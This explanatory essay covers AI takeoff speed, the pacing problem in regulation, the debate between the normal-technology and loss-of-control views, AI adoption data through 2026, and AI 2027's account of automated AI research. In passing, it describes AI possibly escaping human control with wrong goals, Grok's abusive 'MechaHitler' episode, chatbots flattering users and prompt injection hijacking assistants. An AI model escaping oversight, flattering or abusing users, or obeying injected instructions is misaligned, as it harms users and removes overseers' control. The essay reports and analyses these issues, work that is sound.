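# Takeoff speed and whether institutions can keep pace with AI

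## How fast AI improves and how fast institutions respond

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from a useful tool to outperforming people at almost all cognitive work. Estimates range from days to decades. The speed matters because lawmakers, regulators, firms and professions need time to respond to a new technology. They had decades to respond to electricity and the internet. Some researchers expect AI to spread in much the same way and think institutions can adapt again. Others expect AI to soon speed up its own development, so a danger could arrive before the people responsible have worked out how to respond.

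A new AI capability reaches society in two steps, deployment and diffusion. Deployment makes the capability available to users, and a company can do this in a day. Diffusion, in which people and organisations start using the capability and change their work, rules and habits around it, usually takes far longer. So knowing when AI will be able to do a job isn't enough to predict when people will let it do that job.

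### From the intelligence explosion to a test for slow takeoff

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and thought it beyond question. Later writers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation is better at building the next. "Full RSI" means that no people are involved. A more modest prospect is research automation, in which AI does the work of AI researchers and engineers.

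Good's argument does not specify a speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated speed as an open question and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to let it climb for 28 minutes and then shut it down. It was slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same value of k can therefore produce growth that is manageable or too fast to control, depending on how long each round of the reaction takes.

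Yudkowsky offered the pile as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but three scenarios follow its pattern. In a "fizzle", each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, and progress peters out. In "combustion", AI takes over more and more of the thinking done in the economy, until world output doubles in between a month and a year. In an "explosion", which others call a hard takeoff, one system rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and pulls ahead without needing new chip factories. Which scenario to expect depends on the returns to research, which later modellers have tried to express in equations.

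In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human-level to radically beyond human ability. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. People now often use "fast" more loosely, for takeoffs completed in months, or even in a year or two.

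Much of Bostrom's case rests on a "crossover", the point past which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, shows how far an ordinary firm is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. Staff who spend half a per cent of their hours searching save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes only slightly sooner. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* generalises the objection, arguing that positive feedback loops are common but very few grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts the loop itself, because AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and a system left to choose its own research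 questions has no such check. That is a good reason to expect people to stay involved in the research for a while, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since a half-automated laboratory may still move much faster than an unaided one.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that observers could check. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year it takes about 23 years, so even the "slow" case would be an upheaval. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to the whole of economic history, looking for any doubling in n years that had no earlier doubling in 4n years. It found two, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial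 Revolution was slow by this standard. The older of the two, around the beginnings of agriculture, rests on sparse records.

World output is a crude measure of AI progress, however. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 per cent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent. Total output rises by 12 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and more than fivefold in the third. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, yet the economy fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. A government that relied on growth figures would have only about a year of mildly faster growth as warning before output surged.

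### Sudden, fast and early

That example separates whether progress is continuous from how fast it is, two ideas that the word "takeoff" tends to merge. Continuous progress is progress without sudden jumps. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it would take to match it. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007, and jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology. But a feedback loop in which each step comes only slightly sooner than the last contains no jump, and its progress can still become very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

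The comparison comes from a discussion of a model by Tom Davidson, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within a further year. Many people would have called this forecast a "slow takeoff", since it has no sudden break. The period it covers ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so a claim that takeoff will be "fast" means little without stated start and end points. Davidson's percentages also describe only what AI could do, and firms would still have to adapt it to their work.

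The speed of a takeoff is separate from its date. A takeoff could begin next year and last for two decades, or begin in 2070 and be over in a week. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people mishear "slow takeoff" as "AI will come later". If two forecasters agree on when AI will surpass people at everything, the one who expects a gradual climb must expect powerful AI sooner, because the climb has to start earlier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. This is plausible for institutions, because a regulator can learn more from a year with a working system than from a year of speculation about one.

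### Why rules arrive late

Legal scholars were writing about "the pacing problem" well before the current AI boom, and the term appears in the title of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the law professor Gary Marchant describes the problem as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Marchant had taken part in discussions of nanotechnology where some participants insisted that only binding law would do. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. Marchant prefers "soft law", such as codes of conduct and private standards, which organisations can adopt quickly and drop if they fail. But when he and a colleague examined 634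 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they were followed.

Speeding up the legislature would still leave the problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow", because people have invested in the technology and built their lives around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description in full.

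Regulation has worked better since then than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lags and then catches up. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up. It helped that regulators already knew the pollutants, even where the engines were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power instead relied on layers of backup and a small number of competent operators. But catching up counts as success only if the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible loss. The review finds control hardest where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits AI well.

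One response is sectoral governance, in which the bodies that already oversee fields such as medicine, finance and transport also regulate the use of AI in those fields. A medicines regulator has inspectors, legal powers and long experience of what goes wrong in hospitals, so it can start asking questions about a diagnostic system without a new law. The approach works less well for a danger that appears inside an AI developer before the system is used in any sector.

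Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. Backup systems, spare hospital beds and quick software repairs all add to it. Collingridge's own remedies would too, including keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate error. Building resilience doesn't require predicting the exact danger in advance. This partly eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. Resilience helps little, however, against harms that society can't recover from.

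### Two views of what is coming

People who hold the normal-technology view expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, so that existing kinds of institution can manage them. They can accept that AI is improving quickly, because they claim that faster progress in the laboratory shortens only part of the long process from invention to widespread use. *AGI is not a milestone* applies this view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people in all areas. It argues that no particular threshold of capability matters much, and that crossing one would have no immediate effect on the world. On this view, sectoral governance and resilience are the natural tools, since problems will emerge gradually as AI is used.

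People who hold the loss-of-control view think that AI may escape human control, and that automating AI research is a likely route to systems powerful enough to do so. Slow diffusion offers less protection here, because a system can help build its successor without any hospital or bank adopting it. Speed is part of their worry because it leaves less time to discover that a system has the wrong goals. Yudkowsky, for one, held that even a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on what the AI was trying to achieve.

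### The response window

Both camps compare two lengths of time. The response lag is the time an institution needs to go from noticing a problem to having a working remedy. A law with no inspectors to enforce it does not yet count as a working remedy. The response window is the time between the first clear warning of a danger and the danger itself.

Faster AI progress can shorten the time institutions have to respond without shortening the time they need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The faster pace matters only because people do not speed up too. The effect is the same as if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes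 a day.

A simple formula captures the comparison. Let G be the amount of AI progress that separates the warning from the danger, measured in years at some past pace. Let s be the speed multiplier, the current rate of progress divided by the rate in that same past period. Then

response window = G / s

and an institution copes only if its response lag is shorter than that. Suppose a danger lies two years of past progress beyond its warning, and take two hypothetical institutions, one with a lag of three years and the other with a lag of three months.

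| Speed multiplier (s) | Response window | Lag of three years | Lag of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 12 months late | 21 months to spare |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months late | 9 months to spare |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 33.6 months late | about 18 days late |

Acceleration changes the outcome only for the quicker institution, which keeps up until s exceeds 8. The slower one fails to keep up even at the old pace, which is the ordinary pacing problem. A slow takeoff would not let it keep up unless progress fell below two-thirds of its former rate.

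The formula is crude because it measures time from a clear warning, and people miss warnings or argue about them. At s = 2, six months of dispute uses up half the window. Some of the earliest signs may also appear where outsiders cannot see them, during internal use (a developer's use of its own AI systems before or without releasing them).

The multiplier, s, may also rise while the institution is responding. If s is 1 on the day of the warning and doubles every six months, the two years of progress take about 11.5 months. An official who assumed s would stay at 1 would have planned for 24 months.

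Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It treats the danger as a deadline, although for some harms a late remedy is still worth having. It also applies one speed to everything, when the slowest necessary step, or bottleneck, limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. A danger that depends on laboratory experiments or new factories may therefore approach much more slowly than progress in software would suggest.

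Finally, an institution can begin before there is any warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow-moving institutions, can only be taken in advance. A regulator that needs three years and starts two and a half years before the warning has six months of work left when it comes. It would finish in time at s = 2 but not at s = 10. However, it would have done most of the work knowing little about the harm it was preparing for, which is the problem Collingridge described.

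## AI as Normal Technology and the evidence on how fast AI is adopted

The fullest statement of the normal-technology view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this partly as a prediction and partly as advice, and the prediction could fail if firms and governments ignored the advice and rushed to hand control to AI systems.

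### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider change in organisations, laws and habits that makes the product pay off. (Outside their essay, "diffusion" usually covers both of the last two stages.)

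Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research tools. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk based on the essay, adds what limits the speed of each stage and how to measure its progress. The table below adapts both.

| Stage | Example from law | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new language model | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas | Benchmarks |
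| Innovation | A research tool built on the model | Making the tool reliable | Trials comparing people with and without the tool |
| Adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | Time to learn, concerns about safety | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Firms and courts reorganise their work | Organisational change, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Progress at one stage is a poor guide to progress at the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, and lawyers' daily work is mostly something else. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but not consistently enough for people to rely on it.

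The later stages also feed back into the first. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, contrasts the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in three hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they had to practise on real roads, which took two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work resembles driving more than chess. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its staff's heads or in trade secrets, and new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people. If so, slow adoption delays AI's effects and also holds back its abilities, because AI can't learn a job well until people let it try.

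This is why "AI as Normal Technology" calls the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impact. An imaginary technology might need one year for invention, one for innovation, three for adoption and five for diffusion, ten years in all. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls only to 9.1 years. If AI also doubles the speed of the other three stages, the total falls to 4.6 years.

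So the argument depends heavily on whether better AI can speed up the later stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the argument that it can, because highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their reply is convincing for a clinical trial that has to wait for patients to recover, but less so for a firm that is slow because it has too few people to redesign its procedures, since a capable AI might do some of that work.

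### Why safety-critical uses come last

AI adoption is most limited where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

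*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* re-examines twelve deployments of clinical AI, including a newer version of Epic's tool that better distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without. It argues that clinicians work around even accurate systems when a hospital hasn't decided who acts on an alert or who is accountable for a mistake, questions that a better model or more computing power won't settle.

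Safety testing also takes time. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a driverless car has a serious failure less than once per million miles. A car that fails exactly that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving three million miles without a failure, so the developer needs about three million failure-free miles. Ten test cars driving 100 miles a day would take more than eight years, while a thousand would take a month. But putting a thousand cars on the road before the test is finished exposes the public to the risk the test is meant to rule out. This is the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety limits how fast each round of learning can grow.

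Driverless cars are now well past the testing stage. *Lab vs. Life* noted in 2025 that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, still weren't available on freeways or in snow after 20 years of development. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that by November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

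That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued them on city streets.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety-critical technologies spread slowly, and Waymo's long development and later restrictions support that. Despite a good average safety record, the service was restricted after a few alarming errors in real traffic. But its two decades of development don't show how long expansion takes once a system works. In about a year and a half, Waymo opened freeway rides and twice suspended them. A safety-critical technology can therefore spend decades in development and then create a new problem for regulators within months. This problem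 was easier to handle because officials could see it on a public road and restrict the cars only where it arose.

### Why the remedies focus on use

If most harm arises when people use AI, governance within each sector can build on existing safeguards. In medicine, for example, doctors already face malpractice suits and professional codes, and regulators check medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. An AI model that writes an email can't easily detect whether the sender is honest, but email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

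The case for resilience follows from a second premise, that nobody can predict AI's social effects well. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harmful effects of chatbots flattering their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, suggests building resilience by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. They prefer these measures to restricting what AI companies may release.

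Resilience takes time, however, and the same slow institutions have to build it. The guide's example of how hard change can be is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is not known for the skills resilience requires, such as coordinating agencies and funding defences quickly. Slow organisational change delays these defences as well as some of AI's harms. The defences can catch up with the danger only if governments start early or the danger is delayed more than the defences are.

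### How widely, and how deeply, people use AI in 2026

"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main evidence on adoption from an August 2024 survey. About 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. But most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The implied gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

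The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have since turned that survey into a quarterly tracker. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises its main results. Two other series from the tracker cover personal use (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*) and use by managers (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

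| United States | Earlier figure | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours assisted | 4.1% (third quarter of 2024) | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 2.2% |
| Managers who use it for work | 49.6% (second quarter of 2025) | 71.9% |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use it outside work | 45.9% (second quarter of 2025) | 54.8% |

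The tracker's figure for assisted hours in late 2024, 4.1 per cent, is already above the essay's range, so only comparisons within the tracker's series are safe, and these show a clear rise from a low base. Based on people's own estimates, the time saved averages about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week across all workers. If people turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would be a little over 2 per cent higher. That would raise the level of output, not its annual growth rate.

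The same figures support very different forecasts. Assisted hours grew by about 28 per cent a year over this period. If that rate continued, AI would assist half of all work hours in roughly eight years. If the share instead rose by the same number of percentage points each year, reaching half would take about 35 years. Less than two years of data is too little to tell which forecast is right, but it does show that AI had not taken over a large part of ordinary work by mid-2026.

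Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, studied which tasks people use AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in the worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones they used AI for. Adoption was "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI, but the share passed 70 per cent in only one occupation in six, and in no single task. People doing almost the same work often made different choices about using AI.

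Their explanations fit several of the limits the essay describes. Clerical workers use AI less than forecasts of its abilities would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules, compliance rules or limited technical skills. Liability may limit the use of AI in work that involves care or safety. But they also found that people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks. Workers may need to learn the tool only once before applying it widely, in which case they could keep using it for more tasks even if the models stopped improving.

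Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share is 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 per cent for the months up to May, with 20 to 23 per cent expecting to use AI within six months. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures are not comparable with earlier ones (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, before the change, the adoption rate had risen by 68 per cent in a year. Firms that use AI may use little of it. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, a survey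 of businesses in seven states, 34 per cent of firms said that only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and 25 per cent were still testing them.

There are early signs that AI is affecting productivity. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that adopted more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the difference, and industries that were already growing faster may have been more willing to try it. They found no clear link between AI adoption and changes in employment.

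### Why deployment is not diffusion

People who think adoption is already fast usually compare AI with earlier technologies. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that AI took two years to reach an adoption rate that took the internet about five. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Generative AI also spread faster than the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20 per cent of US adults.

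Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count how many people have tried a product, not how much they use it or what for. People can try a chatbot for free, whereas buying a computer in the 1980s was a serious expense. In the guide, they sum up the distinction as "deployment is not diffusion". For example, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to ChatGPT, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

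Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably count that example as evidence that products matter more than raw capabilities, but it also weakens their case, because it shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption very quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which could choose a thinking model automatically, use of thinking models went up dramatically. Millions of people adopted the better models without learning anything new, because the company had redesigned the product.

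Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because growth slowed once curious people had tried it, and a year later the figure was only about 200 million. Growth then recovered, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Access to AI has spread about as fast as enthusiasts claimed, but work has changed at closer to the pace Narayanan and Kapoor described.

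### What the electric factory can and can't show

Electricity is the usual model for slow diffusion. According to *AI's three stage revolution*, commercial power stations arrived in 1882, but electricity supplied only 25 per cent of factories' energy in 1909 and did little for productivity until the 1920s. Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory to suit the work. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* traces this explanation to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, who compared the electric dynamo with the computer. Steam was also slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's nineteenth-century gains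 came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

An office that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures resembles the factory with one big motor. But people on both sides sometimes conclude too much from this precedent. It can't show that AI will have modest effects, since electricity eventually transformed manufacturing. Weak productivity figures after a few years don't help to distinguish the two views either, because nobody could have predicted the changes of the 1920s from the factory statistics of 1886.

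The analogy with electricity is weakest on the cost of reorganising. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas a firm adopting AI can rewrite a procedure in an afternoon, and much of the computing equipment it needs is already in place. Persuading staff, insurers and customers to trust the new procedure takes longer. The history of electricity therefore supports the claim that reorganisation matters, but not a forecast that AI adoption will take forty years.

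### The objection that careless users set the pace

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor was the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues. The group had also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. For example, in 2025 the social media platform X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. X took the chatbot down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

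Alexander also thinks that hospital prediction tools are the wrong test of AI adoption, because a hospital had to choose a tool, pay for it and train its staff, while a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. He calls general-purpose systems abnormal because they fit into existing work much as a junior colleague does.

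The guide responds that these headline figures mix trivial and serious uses. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. That is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 76 per cent, and the gap shows how much the result depends on the question, since a doctor who has asked ChatGPT about a patient once may not rely on it every week.

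The 2026 data partly support both sides. Alexander was right that individuals can adopt AI before their employers do. By the second quarter of 2026, 39 per cent of workers had used generative AI in the past week, though a few months earlier firms employing only about a third of the workforce had reported using it. But the share of working hours assisted by AI is still small, which suggests that most people use it to aid their own judgement rather than replace it. Alexander replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. He points to suspicions that a White House official used a chatbot to work out tariff rates, which would have taken a single session. The government denied it. The example is unproven, but the general point holds. Hours of use help measure AI's effect on the economy but not its risks, since a single careless use can cause serious harm.

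Alexander's most important argument is about three groups he expects to adopt AI early: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation of their internal work and know their own systems better than anyone, so slow adoption elsewhere need not delay them in automating research. Surveys of ordinary workplaces cannot test this claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that harm still requires AI to act on the world outside the laboratory, where other limits apply. But in their May 2026 essay they acknowledge that attackers are an exception, because they do not need "the slow process of organizational adoption" to cause harm. Their answer to misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient the targets are. The evidence on slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual change in the economy, but a weak reason to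 expect criminal uses to grow gradually.

Alexander also rejects the idea that AI must learn slowly from real use. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that driverless cars needed may only show that current AI learns inefficiently. A system that learned as much from each mile as a person does could catch up quickly. But if it had to prove a failure rate below one in a million miles, it would still need to drive enough miles to show this, or be tested in a simulation that regulators trust.

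### What would change Narayanan's mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan tried to find observations that would distinguish their views. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, worries that AI companies will put most of their effort into using AI to speed up AI research and much less into products. The public would see little change for a few years and then face a system far more capable than anything it had prepared for.

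Cotra distinguished the question of when AI will have reached every job, which depends on the most cautious professions, from the question of where AI will first have explosive consequences, which may depend on a single company or criminal. Narayanan mostly addresses the first question. Slow adoption in medicine or law would not reassure Cotra, because she is mostly asking the second.

Narayanan's answer was that "slow takeoff is core to my thinking", along with the gap between capability and adoption. He also predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. These statements are in tension, because if the effects will be gradual in any case, his argument does not need a slow takeoff. If it does need one, the speed of AI research matters more than "AI as Normal Technology" allows. One way to reconcile the statements is to separate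 his economic argument, which can hold even if laboratory progress is rapid, from his confidence that society will get enough warning of new dangers. That confidence depends much more on speed, because he expects small versions of a problem to appear first and help society develop something like an immune system.

Narayanan would be most convinced by an experiment in which a system learned a skill such as driving, wedding planning or drafting a legal complaint entirely or mostly in the laboratory. Cotra proposed looking inside AI companies for signs that they had begun deferring to AI on a wide range of decisions, including how to spend money. Narayanan agreed that this would be "really strong evidence" and supported making companies reveal enough for outsiders to see it.

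Cotra then suggested a publicly visible test, the arrival in 2025 or 2026 of a general personal assistant that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said that would "definitely be a big shift". Developers would have had to overcome half a dozen barriers within a year or two, including poor reliability, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in an email hijack the assistant.

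Products that broadly match the description now exist. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

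The products arrived within Cotra's deadline, at a price that makes cost a minor barrier. It is harder to judge whether they work well enough. Opening an account shows interest, but under Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction it is closer to deployment than to diffusion. A better test would measure how many bookings and messages the agents complete without correction, and whether people still trust them with their money six months later. Until someone publishes such figures, the launches seriously challenge the normal-technology view but do not refute it. They suggest that the step from model to product can be much quicker than it has been for driverless cars, at least where a mistake means a wrong ticket rather than a death.

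### The restatement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, after both agents had launched, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and announced a new research organisation, STABL. They place views of AI on a chart according to how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are in one corner, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in a third corner, which takes both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

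Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the central claim of "AI as Normal Technology", that the pace of transformation will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in AI's abilities. They also still want a range of defences, with resilience at the centre. However, their four summary theses do not repeat the prediction that change will take decades.

In 2025 the bottlenecks mainly explained why change would be slow, but in 2026 Kapoor and colleagues call identifying them only the starting point. If clinical trials prevent AI from delivering new medicines quickly, the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to driverless cars, despite evidence that they are safer than human drivers, as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. This creates a tension for anyone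 relying on slow diffusion as protection, because reforms that bring AI's benefits sooner may also remove some of the delay that gives regulators time to learn.

The biggest change concerns recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they had barely discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, although they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. Measuring progress towards it is now first on their research agenda, because the automation of AI research could give early warning that their forecast is failing. They have not accepted their opponents' forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, a judgement that rests partly on their own early tests of AI research agents.

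## AI 2027 and the expectation that AI will automate AI research

The automation of AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed in 2025, drives the events in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published this scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025, when AI agents still make mistakes on simple errands, to the end of 2027, when AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down, and they recommend neither.

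The plot of AI 2027 includes spies and a stolen model, but it rests on an argument about how AI research could be automated. Coding is the easiest part of AI research to automate, because there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can check whether it works. A company that automates its coding can do research faster, and it can use the extra research to teach its systems the harder parts of the job, such as deciding which experiments to run. Once AI can do those too, each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next.

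### From faster coding to faster research

AI 2027 tracks this process with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of work with AI produces as much progress in algorithms as 1.5 weeks without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments. Unlike the speed multiplier s, which covers all AI progress, this multiplier leaves out growth in computing power. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to that growth, so at a multiplier of 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

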